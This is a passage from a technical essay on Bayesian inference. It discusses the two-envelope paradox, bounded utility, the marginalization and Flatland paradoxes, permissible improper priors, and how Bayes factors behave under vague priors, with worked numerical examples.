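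He concludes that you can prefer B to A given every possible value of some quantity without having any reason to prefer B overall. So on his account, swapping can be favorable at every amount only if the mean is infinite, and even then you can't infer that you should swap without looking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* gives the same diagnosis and calls the failed principle the conglomerability of expected utility. Countable additivity makes probabilities conglomerable over countable partitions, but it doesn't do the same for expected values when payoffs are unbounded.

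A person with a proper prior can lose money by swapping. Suppose a player with Broome's prior can look in her envelope and then swap for a fee of 5% of what she finds. The other envelope is worth at least 10% more on average, so she always pays to swap. Let the two amounts be X and 2X. If she held the smaller amount, she ends up with 2X less a fee of 0.05X, or 1.95X. If she held the larger amount, she ends up with X less a fee of 0.1X, or 0.9X. If she never swapped, she would have X or 2X with the same even chances. Her choices therefore cost her 0.075X on average, whatever X is, and she could have worked this out before looking.

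Clark and Shackel take this kind of loss seriously. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, they construct a prior with an infinite mean for which the average gains at each amount, weighted by the probability of that amount, add up to 7/12 of a dollar. The same calculation based on the other envelope gives −7/12, and grouping by pairs gives 0. All three totals are finite, so infinite totals can't explain the disagreement. They argue that only the grouping by pairs is correct, because wherever you stop adding, you have included the loss that matches each gain. They conclude that a player should ignore what she finds in her envelope, unless it is $1.

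Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, reject both parts of this. Standard decision theory leaves the expected gain undefined if it depends on the order of the terms, so it doesn't rank swapping a sealed envelope against keeping it. They add that someone who prefers another grouping has no reason to accept that matched cases must be grouped together in the sum. Once you have looked inside the envelope, only two outcomes are possible, so the expected gain is an ordinary sum of two terms. The average gain over games with other amounts is irrelevant to your choice.

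They are right about the single choice. Someone who has found $16 and will never play again gains nothing by considering games in which she found something else. But the 5% fee shows that Clark and Shackel have a point about policies, because a player who could commit in advance would do better, for every X, to rule out paying it.

Ackermans usefully suggests that the 7/12 is the value you expect to place on swapping *after* you look, which may differ from the value you place on it now. To infer your present value from the later one, you need a further principle, such as that you should avoid an option if you are certain you will later wish you had chosen differently. Ackermans thinks the paradox gives us reason to doubt such principles.

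This weakens the case against the 1/x prior. A person who holds that prior would swap at every amount, and would pay a fee of almost 25% to do so. But some proper priors have the same fault to a lesser degree, so the paradox alone doesn't show that the infinite total is the cause.

### Other measures of the gain

The argument for switching is based on gains in dollars. You could instead measure gains as a fraction of what you have, or as a change in the logarithm of your money. The table gives the average gain from swapping, first for a given pair of amounts and then for a given amount in your envelope under the 1/x prior.

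| How you measure the gain | Average for a given X | Average for a given A |
|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 0 | A/4 |
| As a fraction of A | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| As a change in ln(money) | 0 | 0 |

Only the gain in dollars depends on what you hold fixed. Its size grows with the amounts, while the other two measures have the same two possible values at every scale.

The fractional gain is no reason to swap, because it uses A as the unit, the mistake Ackermans identified. On the log scale, doubling and halving are equal steps in opposite directions, and the average gain is zero. So if the value of money to you is proportional to its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the 18th century, the 1/x prior makes you indifferent to swapping at every amount.

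This shows that the advice to swap depends on your *utility*, the value you place on money, as well as on the prior. If u(a) is the utility of a dollars and the odds are even, swapping is attractive when

u(2a) − u(a) > u(a) − u(a/2).

In words, the next doubling must be worth more to you than the last one was. This can be true even if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount, the average utility of swapping is still 6% higher than the utility of keeping your envelope.

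Now suppose utility has an upper bound. For swapping to be attractive at every amount, each doubling would have to be worth more than the one before. If the doubling from $1 to $2 is worth one unit of utility, a thousand more doublings would be worth over a thousand units, and enough doublings would exceed any bound. Equivalently, utility would have to be a strictly convex (upward-curving) function of ln a, and no bounded function on the whole line is strictly convex. So a person with bounded utility won't want to swap at every amount, even if she has the 1/x prior.

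The utility function a/(a + s), where a is the amount of money and s is $1 million, rises from 0 towards 1 and reaches 1/2 at a million dollars. With even odds, you are indifferent if you find exactly a million, because the other envelope has a utility of 2/3 or 1/3, which average 1/2. Swapping has the higher expected utility below a million dollars, and keeping your envelope does above it. The ignorant Bayesian therefore gets the stopping point that her prior couldn't provide, and she gets it from what money is worth to her, without believing anything about the amounts in the envelopes.

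Logarithmic utility blocks only the original version of the puzzle, because it has no upper bound. Someone could fill the envelopes so that one holds twice as much *utility* as the other, with amounts such as e, e², e⁴ and e⁸ dollars. The argument for switching then works as before. With bounded utility, every proper prior gives both envelopes the same finite expected utility, so switching can't be better for every amount you might find.

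In *Paradox-Proof Utility Functions for Heavy-Tailed Payoffs*, Powers (2015) looks for the weakest restrictions on utility under which preferring an option at every amount implies preferring it overall. For the original puzzle, utility must satisfy an inequality that relates its values at successive amounts. For Chalmers's coin-toss version, utility must stay below a power function for large amounts, and Powers finds that this limit can be tightened to a constant.

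### Objections to bounded utility

The standard axioms of expected utility theory also give a reason to accept a bound on utility. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with those axioms, so we must exclude such gambles or give up unbounded utility. The paper explores giving up unbounded utility. Excluding the gambles would rule out the power-law distributions that are popular in models of climate change, as well as Broome's priors.

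Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that bounded views have implausible consequences for many kinds of goods. One is extreme risk aversion. If you apply the utility function above to lives, with s at a million, saving 100 million people has a utility of 0.9901, so you would rather save 100 million people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving everyone on Earth. Another is that remote events become relevant to your choices. If the value of good lives levels off as their number grows, the value of one more depends on how many there are already, including in distant galaxies you can't affect. They also find that bounded views still recommend some long shots, though they think unbounded utility has serious problems of its own.

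*Trust in Bayes* summarizes one of these problems, an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. If your utility has no bound, someone can offer you a series of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. A reply in the same piece is that a bound "doesn't solve anything", because someone could still offer you an endless series of swaps that keeps delaying your payoff. That may be a fair answer to a scheme with infinitely many bets, but it doesn't apply to the 5% fee in the envelope game, which the player pays only once. A bound would stop her from paying that fee at large enough amounts.

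The objections have little force when the envelopes contain money. Few people would find it irrational to prefer $100 million for certain to a 99% chance of a trillion, and how much good a fortune can do its owner doesn't depend on distant galaxies. The objections have more force if the envelopes contain something like years of happy life, where each extra year might always add the same amount of value. The ignorant Bayesian would then have to either accept a bound that seems wrong for such goods or swap at every amount while denying that swapping is better overall.

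## Do improper priors lead to contradictory inferences?

An improper prior can cause trouble even when nobody calculates an expected gain. In 1972, the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid showed that such a prior can give two different posteriors for the same quantity from the same data. They studied many more examples with James Zidek in 1973. Statisticians now call the problem the *marginalization paradox*.

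### Two posteriors from one ratio

Suppose you take two exponentially distributed readings, x and y, on the same uncalibrated instrument, and you want to know θ, the ratio of y's mean to x's mean. You have a proper prior π(θ) for this ratio but know almost nothing about the instrument's scale. The reading x has rate θφ and y has rate φ, where a rate is one over the mean, so the scale is 1/φ.

The scale cancels in the ratio z = y/x, which has density

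θ/(θ + z)².

In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, Jaynes tells the story with a lazy Bayesian, who uses only z, and a conscientious one, who uses both readings. The lazy Bayesian multiplies the density of z by the prior and gets a posterior proportional to

π(θ) θ/(θ + z)².

The conscientious Bayesian starts with the density of the two readings, θφ² e^(−φ(θx + y)). Her prior for φ is flat, so she integrates over all positive φ and gets 2θ/(θx + y)³, which equals 2θ/(x³(θ + z)³). The factor 2/x³ is the same for every θ, so her posterior is proportional to

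π(θ) θ/(θ + z)³.

Both posteriors depend on the data only through z, but they differ. Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability, and z is 2. The lazy Bayesian gives the two values relative weights of 1/9 and 4/36, and so finds them equally likely. The conscientious one gives them weights of 1/27 and 4/216, and so finds θ = 1 twice as likely as θ = 4. The lazy Bayesian can't reach the conscientious one's posterior by choosing another prior for θ, because that prior would have to contain the factor 1/(θ + z), which changes with the data.

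Whether the two posteriors agree depends on the prior for φ. If that prior is proportional to 1/φᵏ, the exponent in the conscientious Bayesian's posterior is 3 − k, so the two posteriors agree when k = 1.

Jaynes points out that 1/η has this effect for every scale parameter η. Suppose η sets the scale of y, so that the joint density of y and z is h(z, ζ, y/η)/η, where ζ is the quantity you care about. Multiplying by 1/η and integrating over η gives the density of z given ζ, divided by y. The factor 1/y doesn't depend on ζ, so using all the data gives the same posterior as using z alone. He takes this as further evidence that 1/η expresses complete ignorance of a scale.

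### A bet against the flat prior

In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, Stone, Dawid and Zidek regret having used the word "paradox". They write that a paradox, unlike an inconsistency, goes away when you look at it more closely. They offer to accept many bets based on the conscientious Bayesian's posterior, with a computer drawing θ from an agreed prior and z from its known distribution.

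A gambler betting against the conscientious Bayesian would win on average. Let θ again be 1 or 4 with equal probability, and let the gambler trade tickets that pay $1 if θ is 1, at the price the conscientious Bayesian considers fair. The gambler buys 10 tickets if z is above 2 and sells 12 if z is below 2. The average profit is then about 63 cents per game if θ is 1 and 65 cents if θ is 4. The value of φ doesn't affect these averages, because neither z nor the price depends on it.

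So a Bayesian with a flat prior for φ loses money on average whatever the truth is. With the prior 1/φ, she would have the same posterior as the lazy Bayesian. That posterior comes from a proper prior for θ and the correct density of z, so this scheme would fail.

### Lindley's retreat and Jaynes's reply

Lindley had based his 1965 textbook on Rényi's axioms. In the published discussion of the 1973 paper, he wrote that the paradoxes were "too serious to be ignored and impropriety must go", and he retracted the ideas in his own book. Taraldsen and colleagues also quote a 2013 interview in which he recalled his reaction: "Good heavens, the world is collapsing about me."

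Jaynes thought the alarm was unnecessary. In his view, the two Bayesians disagree because they have different information: one uses what she knows about φ and the other ignores it. If her prior for φ were proper, she would need x itself as well as z. With the prior density λe^(−λφ), for example, her posterior is proportional to

π(θ) θ/(λ + x(θ + z))³.

She and the lazy Bayesian would then disagree for the ordinary reason that she has more data.

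Stone and colleagues use the same formula against the flat prior, which this proper prior approaches as λ goes to zero. Dividing the bracket by λ gives 1 + w(θ + z), where w = x/λ, so the flat prior's answer is accurate only when w is large. But a smaller λ makes φ larger and x smaller in the same proportion, so the distribution of w doesn't depend on λ. If θ is 1, w exceeds 10 in only one game in eleven, however small λ is. When z is 2, the flat prior gives odds of 2 to 1 on θ = 1. The proper prior's odds are always lower, at about 0.5 to 1 for w = 0.1, 1.3 to 1 for w = 1 and 1.9 to 1 for w = 10.

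The prior 1/φ does much better. We can approximate it by the proper prior proportional to φ^(λ−1) e^(−λφ). If λ = 0.01 and θ = 1, w exceeds 1,000 in 93% of games, and in those games the posterior is very close to the lazy Bayesian's.

Jaynes is right that a proper prior would bring x back into the calculation. But this doesn't justify the flat prior, because its posterior is a poor approximation to what someone with one of these proper priors would usually believe.

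### Canceling infinities

Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, finds the mistake in an assumption made by the conscientious Bayesian. Her posterior given x and z doesn't depend on x, so she assumes it is also her posterior given z alone. This step is valid with proper priors because it cancels a finite factor from the top and bottom of Bayes' rule. Here the factor is the integral of 1/x² over all positive x, which is infinite, so it can't be cancelled. Wallstrom compares rejecting improper priors for this reason to rejecting infinity because it doesn't obey the laws of arithmetic.

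The factor is infinite under the prior 1/φ too, although canceling it then happens to do no harm.

Taraldsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion within Rényi's theory. If you start with a flat prior for φ, every range of z has infinite weight, so z alone doesn't give θ a proper posterior. The formula with (θ + z)³ is correct given x and z, and the one with (θ + z)² is correct given φ and z. In the example with z = 2, the odds on θ = 1 are 2 to 1 if you also learn x and 1 to 1 if you also learn φ, whatever the value of either. Lévy's pairs of whole numbers had the same structure, because learning either number made you certain that the other was larger. A proper posterior given z alone would have to agree with both sets of odds, and the theory avoids this contradiction because it gives no such posterior.

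This explains why the theory is consistent, but it doesn't protect anyone from the gambler, whose scheme uses only the posterior given both readings. Oddly, it also means that how you described your ignorance of the instrument stops you from drawing a conclusion, even though you have a proper prior for θ and an observation whose distribution depends only on θ. Stone and colleagues object that this lets an arbitrary choice of prior "overwhelm the science".

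In *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, Wallstrom (2007) notes that Jaynes and his critics agree that an improper prior should stand for a limit of proper ones, but disagree about the kind of limit. Jaynes holds the data fixed while the proper priors spread out, which makes almost any improper prior acceptable. Stone uses a better test, which requires the proper priors' posteriors to approach the improper prior's posterior on average over the data that each proper prior predicts. Wallstrom calls this a *probability limit*. In this example, the prior 1/φ passes Stone's test and the flat prior fails it.

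### A mean divided by a standard deviation

Choosing 1/σ as the prior for a scale doesn't always prevent the conflict. In Stone and Dawid's other example, you have readings from a bell curve with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and you want to know θ = μ/σ. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* finds no paradox in the exponential example if you use the right prior, but describes the paradox's origin in the bell-curve example as "better camouflaged".

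The usual prior is flat in μ and proportional to 1/σ in σ. For a fixed σ, a small change dμ in the mean equals σ dθ, so

dμ dσ/σ = dθ dσ.

In terms of θ and σ, the prior is therefore flat in σ, and the conflict returns. Someone who uses only the ratio of the readings can't reproduce the full posterior with any prior for θ.

You could use 1/σ² instead, which becomes 1/σ when you rewrite the prior in terms of θ. Among priors that are flat in μ, it is also the only power of σ that gives every range of μ and σ exactly the same weight after a change of units. But it causes a worse problem. If you take two readings, μ lies between them with probability 1/2, whatever μ and σ are. Whatever the two readings turn out to be, the prior 1/σ gives a posterior probability of 1/2 that μ lies between them, while 1/σ² gives 71%.

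The conflict over μ/σ is much less serious. Wallstrom reports that the usual priors for shifts and changes of scale give posteriors that are probability limits. If the posterior for all the unknowns is a probability limit, so is the posterior for any one of them, although it may not follow from applying Bayes' rule to part of the data. A proper prior that spreads μ widely enough to resemble the flat prior makes |θ| very large in nearly all cases. For such values, someone who uses only the ratio of the readings and a prior of 1/|θ| gets almost the same posterior. The conflict is confined to values of θ that the proper prior makes very unlikely.

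This example still counts against the idea that ignorance of scale determines a single prior in every problem. With two unknowns, you have to decide whether to apply the 1/σ prior with μ fixed or with μ/σ fixed.

### Flatland

The 71% is an example of *strong inconsistency*, which means that, whatever the data, an event's posterior probability is higher by a fixed margin than its probability under every value of the unknowns. Stone's best-known case is the Flatland paradox.

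Someone tosses a four-sided die marked north, south, east and west, and writes down each result. If a result is the opposite of the entry just before it, they erase both. After an unknown number of tosses, the record is a path θ with no adjacent opposites. They toss the die once more, apply the same rule, and show you the new record x. The problem is to infer from x whether the last toss canceled an earlier one.

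For any given θ, the last toss cancels an entry with probability 1/4, because only one face is the opposite of θ's last entry. (If θ is empty, the probability is zero.) Now suppose the prior is flat over all possible paths. If x is not empty, four paths could have led to it. One is x without its last entry, and the other three are one entry longer than x. Each leads to x with probability 1/4, so each has a posterior probability of 1/4. The last toss canceled an entry if θ was one of the three longer paths, so the posterior probability of a cancellation is 3/4 for every nonempty x. If x is empty, it is 1.

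*On the Flatland Paradox* (2015) credits Bruce Hill with first pointing out that the path's length matters. There are 4 × 3ⁿ⁻¹ paths of length n, so a prior that is flat over paths gives each length three times the weight of the length before it. If you see a record of length 10, the previous length was 9 or 11, and the prior gives length 11 nine times the weight of length 9. This outweighs the die's tendency to lengthen the path, since the die is only three times as likely to add an entry as to cancel one.

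Jaynes objects that the story leaves out the number of tosses. If you know that there were n tosses in all and the final record has length y, then (n − y)/2 of them canceled an earlier entry. You don't know which, and the first can't have been one of them, so the probability that the last one was is

(n − y)/(2(n − 1)).

For 100 tosses, this is 25% if the record has 50 entries and 40% if it has 20. A flat prior over *paths* is very different from a flat prior over *sequences of tosses*, because many sequences can lead to the same short path.

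His answer is clearly more sensible than 3/4, but it weakens his general method. The flat prior is the one that treats all paths alike, just as 1/x treats all units alike. If symmetry leads to a bad prior here, we need a reason to trust it for changes of scale.

### Why changes of scale are different

The reason is that the edge of a large range becomes negligible for changes of scale but not for paths. If you double every amount under the truncated 1/x prior, the share of the weight that moves past the upper limit shrinks to zero as the limits widen. Mathematicians call a group of changes *amenable* if it contains sets whose edges are negligible in this way.

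In Flatland, two-thirds of the paths of up to n steps have exactly n steps, because long paths far outnumber short ones. If you pick one of these paths at random and toss the die again, the new path leaves the set about half the time, and this is true for every large n. Choosing a different set of paths doesn't make this fraction negligible either, because the changes that generate the paths form a *free group*, which is not amenable.

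If you truncate the flat prior at n steps, the limit matters about half the time. Someone who uses the truncated prior and sees a record of n + 1 steps knows that the last toss added an entry, while someone who uses the improper prior still gives a cancellation a probability of 3/4. With the 1/x prior, truncation causes this kind of disagreement only near the ends of the range, and such cases are rare.

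Wallstrom reports Stone's result that, in problems based on a group of transformations, a posterior can be a probability limit only if the group is amenable and the prior is the appropriate invariant one (right Haar measure). A flat prior for a positive quantity fails the second condition, even though the group of scale changes is amenable.

An example by Fraser, Monette and Ng shows how an improper prior can lead to contradictory inferences. The unknown is a positive whole number θ, and the observation x is θ/2 (rounded down), 2θ or 2θ + 1, each with probability 1/3. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is 2x or 2x + 1 is always 2/3, but θ has one of those values only when x is θ/2 rounded down, which happens a third of the time. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, report that the prior 1/θ solves the problem. If you observe 100,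 θ is 50, 200 or 201. The prior 1/θ gives 200 and 201 each about a quarter of the weight of 50, so their total probability is 33%.

This defense doesn't extend to most problems with several related scales, because their changes of variable include stretches in different directions combined with rotations, and the resulting group isn't amenable. Wallstrom concludes that probability limits restore the idea of an objective ignorance prior only in "a very limited domain". McCullagh and Han acknowledge that their interpretation of improper priors as random collections of values doesn't help either, because it leads to a strongly inconsistent posterior in one standard multivariate problem.

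### Permissible priors

Berger and colleagues turn Stone's idea into a condition for using an improper prior. They call a prior *permissible* if it meets two requirements. First, it must give a proper posterior for every possible observation. Second, for some sequence of widening limits, the posterior from the truncated prior must approach the posterior from the full prior, on average over the data that the truncated prior predicts. They compare the two posteriors using *logarithmic divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

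The prior 1/θ is provably permissible when θ is a scale parameter and the data have a density, provided that enormous or tiny values of x/θ are rare enough. Examples include a single reading from an exponential distribution and a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The second is the problem of predicting a lifetime T from an age. If the prior is truncated to limits on T that are a factor of a million apart, the average total variation distance between the posteriors from the truncated and full priors is about 7%. It falls to 3.6% when the limits are a factor of a trillion apart.

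Only very strange data violate the condition on x/θ. The counterexample, converted to one about scale, is a measurement that has a 14% chance of being too high by a factor of more than 10⁴³⁴. Even then, the 1/θ prior gives ranges that contain the true value as often as they should. The requirement of a proper posterior is more likely to matter. The prior 1/λ is permissible for a rate if you observe the waiting time until the first event, but not if you count the events in one day, because the count might be zero, which would make the posterior improper.

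The theorem doesn't apply to the envelopes, because A/X is always 1 or 2 and so has no density, but we can check directly whether the 1/x prior is permissible. If we truncate the prior at $1 and $1 million, the posterior differs from the untruncated one only when you can tell from the amount which envelope you have, which happens 5% of the time. The average logarithmic divergence between the two posteriors is ln 2 times this probability. Since the probability goes to zero as the limits widen, so does the divergence, and the 1/x prior is permissible.

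### Why a strongly inconsistent prior cannot be permissible

Berger and colleagues suspected from examples that permissible priors are never strongly inconsistent. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026) prove this in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors and permissible priors*.

Suppose an event has probability at most α under every value of the unknown, but the improper prior gives it a posterior probability of at least β for all data, where β is greater than α. Any proper prior gives the event an overall probability of at most α, because that probability is an average over values of the unknown. It is also the average of the proper prior's posterior probabilities over the data that prior predicts. The improper prior's posterior probabilities, averaged over the same data, are at least β. So the improper prior's posterior probability for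 the event is higher than the proper prior's by at least β − α on average.

In Flatland, this bound is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. It also applies to a flat prior for X in the two-envelopes problem. For every X, the probability that you hold the smaller amount is 1/2, but the flat prior gives a posterior probability of 2/3 whatever amount you find. The posterior from any proper prior must therefore differ from the flat prior's posterior by at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 on average. If you truncate the flat prior at a high limit, the average difference is almost exactly 1/6, and nearly all of it comes from the quarter of cases in which the amount you find is above the limit.

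The converse of the theorem is false. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié construct a prior that has neither kind of inconsistency they define but still isn't permissible.

Their other kind is *weak inconsistency*, in which every posterior probability of an event is higher than every probability of the event given the unknown, but not by a fixed margin. Suppose you weigh something, and the error in the logarithm of the weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true weight exceeds the reading with probability 50%, whatever the true weight is. Under the 1/x prior, the posterior probability is also 50%. Under a flat prior for the weight, it is 84% whatever the reading is, so the flat prior is strongly inconsistent.

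Their example of weak inconsistency amounts to adding these two priors, which gives the density 1/x + 1. The posterior probability is then 71% if the reading is 1 and 50.06% if it is 0.001. It always exceeds 1/2 but approaches 1/2 as the reading shrinks. This prior is nevertheless permissible if you lower the bottom limit much faster than you raise the top one. If you move both limits at the same rate on the log scale, the average distance between the posteriors approaches 0.52. The example disproves Berger and colleagues' suspicion that success with one sequence of limits would guarantee success with all of them.

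### The envelopes, and what would settle the matter

The average gain from swapping is zero given any X, but under the 1/x prior it is A/4 given any amount A. This looks like the same kind of inconsistency, but Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié's definitions cover only bounded quantities, such as probabilities, and the gain from swapping is unbounded.

The restriction to bounded payoffs is essential, because their argument averages the same quantity in two orders, and for an unbounded quantity the two results can differ even under a proper prior. For example, Broome's proper prior gives an average gain of at least 20 cents at every amount, although the average gain is zero for every X. Without the restriction, the test would reject some proper priors too.

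The 1/x prior is permissible, so in the envelope problem it can't be strongly inconsistent for bounded payoffs, including the gain in utility from swapping if utility is bounded. But it is weakly inconsistent, as Thomas Cover's guessing game shows. The posterior probability that the player with the random threshold guesses wrong is 1/2 whatever amount the player sees, yet the probability of a wrong guess given X is below 1/2 for every X.

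A gambler who can raise the stakes without limit does better. Suppose the gambler finds A dollars and bets log₂ A dollars, at even odds, that A is the larger amount. If A is below $1, the logarithm is negative and the bet is on the smaller amount. If the envelopes hold $4 and $8, the gambler wins $3 after finding $8 and loses $2 after finding $4, for an average profit of 50 cents. The average is the same for every other X, yet someone with the 1/x prior considers every one of these bets fair. But large stakes also lead to losses under Broome's prior. A player with that prior who pays a 5% fee to swap loses at least 7.5 cents on average, whatever X is.

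| Stakes | Profit the gambler needs for every X | Proper priors | 1/x prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Above some fixed amount | All safe | Safe |
| Bounded | Above zero | All safe | Not safe |
| Unbounded | Above some fixed amount | Some not safe | Not safe |

Only the middle row distinguishes the 1/x prior from every proper prior. A theorem about unbounded payoffs probably wouldn't help distinguish them, because for any payoff that grows without limit, however slowly, some proper prior gives it an infinite average. The dispute therefore depends on whether it is irrational to accept bets that lose on average for every X when the average loss can be as small as you like.

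A defender of 1/x can point out that the player with the threshold stands to gain little. Suppose she bets $1 on her guess in each of a series of games where X is $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on. Across these games, the chances that her threshold falls between the two amounts add up to at most one, so her total expected profit is at most $1, however many games she plays. If X were the same in every game, she could go on winning, but her opponent would soon learn the amounts and stop accepting even odds.

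A critic would have to show that such losses matter in a realistic series of bounded bets, where the person with the 1/x prior learns from earlier games. That would be a reason to reject 1/x that didn't also count against proper priors.

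## What happens when hypotheses are compared and the prior's constant is arbitrary

A scientist may want to know whether a quantity has one particular value, not just how large it is. This means comparing two hypotheses, each with its own prior. An improper prior causes a problem here because its arbitrary constant, which cancels in estimation, no longer cancels.

### One prior, many answers

Suppose a waiting time x has an exponential distribution with mean θ, so its density is (1/θ)e^(−x/θ). Under hypothesis 0, θ is exactly 1. Under hypothesis 1, θ is unknown and has the prior c/θ. You observe x = 3.

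If you assume hypothesis 1 and only want to estimate θ, c cancels in Bayes' rule, and the posterior median is 3/ln 2, or about 4.3.

To compare the hypotheses, you need the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities (here densities) that they gave to the data. Hypothesis 0 gives x the density e^(−x). Hypothesis 1 gives it the integral of (1/θ)e^(−x/θ) × c/θ over all positive θ, which is c/x. The Bayes factor for hypothesis 1 is therefore

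c e^x / x, or 6.7c when x = 3.

Only one of the two densities contains the arbitrary constant c, so c does not cancel in the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is 6.7 when c is 1, 47 when c is 7, and 0.0067 when c is 0.001. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) points out that an analyst can make the Bayes factor favor either hypothesis by changing c.

Setting c to 1 favors hypothesis 1 whatever you observe, because e^x/x is never below 2.7. The resulting Bayes factor is also larger than any proper prior allows. With a proper prior, the Bayes factor is an average of the factors for particular values of θ, so it cannot exceed the factor for the best-fitting value, θ = 3, which is only 2.46. The 1/θ prior is permissible for a single exponential reading, but permissibility concerns only the posterior within one hypothesis, not comparisons between hypotheses.

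### Limits fix the constant but not the answer

If you truncate the prior to the range from 1/L to L, its total must be one, so c has to be 1/(2 ln L). The Bayes factor now has a definite value, but it depends on L:

| L | Posterior median of θ under hypothesis 1 | Bayes factor for hypothesis 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.02 | 1.08 |
| 10³ | 4.31 | 0.48 |
| 10⁶ | 4.33 | 0.24 |
| 10¹² | 4.33 | 0.12 |

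As L grows, the median converges, but the Bayes factor keeps falling towards zero. When L is a million, the prior spans twelve factors of ten, so only a twelfth of its probability is on values of θ between 1 and 10, which fit an observation of 3 best. Most of the rest is on values that make that observation very improbable.

This is one form of the *Jeffreys–Lindley effect*. In 1957, Lindley tested whether a mean equalled a specific value, against an alternative that spread its probability evenly over an interval. Maurice Bartlett noticed that Lindley had forgotten to divide by the interval's width. *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (Lovric, 2025) recounts Bartlett's remark that an infinite interval produces a "silly answer", in which the specific value is certain to be right whatever the data.

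Lovric wants to call this Bartlett's anomaly, because Lindley's own paradox was about having more data, not a vaguer prior. A result can be just significant at the 5% level while the posterior probability of the exact value is 95%, if the sample is large enough. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, shows that the two phenomena share a formula. For readings that follow a bell curve, with a bell-curve prior under the alternative, the Bayes factor in favor of the exact value is

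√(1 + n) × e^(−nt²/(2(1 + n))),

where t is the distance of the average reading from that value, in standard errors. Here n can be the number of readings, with a prior as wide as the error in one reading. It can also be the ratio of the prior's variance to the error variance, with just one reading. For t = 1.96 and n = 16,818, the factor is 19 either way. Lovric is still right that the remedies differ, since a sensible proper prior removes Bartlett's problem but not Lindley's.

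The effect is slow for the 1/θ prior, because c shrinks only with the logarithm of L. Under hypothesis 0, x has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching 10. If x were 10, L would have to exceed 10⁴⁷⁸ before the Bayes factor fell below 1. A flat prior on θ from 0 to M is far more sensitive to its limit. Raising M from a thousand to a million would reduce the Bayes factor for x = 3 from 0.11 to 0.0002.

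### Where the prior goes as the limits widen

Bioche and Druilhet argue that the limit isn't paradoxical if you look at the prior for both hypotheses together. If each hypothesis has probability 1/2, half the prior weight is at θ = 1 and the other half is spread between 1/L and L. As L grows, the weight at 1 stays fixed, but the spread-out weight between any two fixed positive values of θ goes to zero. The combined priors therefore converge q-vaguely to a prior with all its weight at θ = 1. The posteriors also converge to certainty that θ = 1, because the density of x goes to zero as θ goes to 0 or infinity.

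Keeping c fixed as the limits widen requires giving hypothesis 1 a higher prior probability. For c = 1, the prior odds on it must be 2 ln L to 1, which is 28 to 1 when L is a million and 55 to 1 when L is a trillion. So getting the 6.7 requires being almost sure from the start that hypothesis 0 is false. Robert proposed an adjustment of this kind in 1993 but now considers it flawed, because it sets the odds using the prior density at a single point, and probability theory doesn't define that value uniquely.

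The Bayes factor doesn't go to zero in every problem. Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, tests whether the mean μ of a bell curve is zero, using an alternative prior proportional to 1/|μ| for |μ| between 1/L and L. He shows that the factor for the alternative has a lower bound of 1/4 as L grows. For any fixed data, it approaches 1/2, because half of the prior ends up so close to zero that it predicts the same data as the null hypothesis, and the other half so far away that it contributes nothing. If |μ| instead ranges from 1/L to L², the factor approaches 1/3. In both cases the factor approaches p, the share of a finitely additive prior that lies below every positive number.

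Bioche and Druilhet prove a related result for alternatives that all come to resemble the null hypothesis. One example compares the Poisson distribution with two families of count distributions, the binomial and the negative binomial, which both approach the Poisson as a parameter grows. If the three start with probability 1/3 each and the prior spreads over ever larger values of that parameter, the posterior probability of each approaches 1/3, whatever the data. The vague prior still prevents the data from having any influence, although here it doesn't favor the null hypothesis.

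### When both hypotheses share the scale

Statisticians often say, as *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) does, that Bayes factors can't be used with improper priors. *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026) argues that this is too strong, because hypotheses can share an improper prior for a parameter they have in common.

Take the two exponential readings from the marginalization paradox again, now with x = 1 and y = 10. Under one hypothesis their means are equal (θ = 1), and under the other y's mean is four times x's (θ = 4). If the scale has the prior c/φ, where 1/φ is y's mean, the density of the readings is

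cθ/(θx + y)².

The constant c then cancels, and the Bayes factor for θ = 4 over θ = 1 is 4 × 11²/14², or 2.47. You get the same number from the ratio y/x alone, with no prior for the scale. Truncating the prior makes no difference in the limit either, since both hypotheses get the same constant.

Jeffreys already worked this way. As Kass and Wasserman explain, he used his estimation priors for parameters that both hypotheses shared, but chose a separate prior for the one he was testing. To test whether the mean of a bell curve was zero, he kept 1/σ for the standard deviation σ under both hypotheses. For the mean in units of σ, he used a Cauchy distribution, a proper prior with very heavy tails. He chose it partly because a set of identical, nonzero readings should completely refute the hypothesis of a zero mean, and a prior with lighter tails doesn't give that result.

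Robert credits James Berger and colleagues with partly justifying shared improper priors in 1998, but objects that giving both hypotheses the "same" constant doesn't justify them by itself. The two readings support his objection. A shared flat prior for φ also has a constant that cancels, but it gives a Bayes factor of 1.94, while the ratio gives 2.47. The prior 1/φ is justified because it agrees with an inference that doesn't depend on scale.

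### Using part of the data to fix the constant

If the parameter appears in only one hypothesis, you can use some of the data to turn its improper prior into a proper posterior, and then compare the hypotheses on the rest. Berger and Luis Pericchi developed this idea in 1996 as the *intrinsic Bayes factor*. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (Betancourt, Clare and Pericchi, 2026) describes how the constants cancel. You multiply the Bayes factor for all the data by the reverse Bayes factor for a small *training sample*, so c appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

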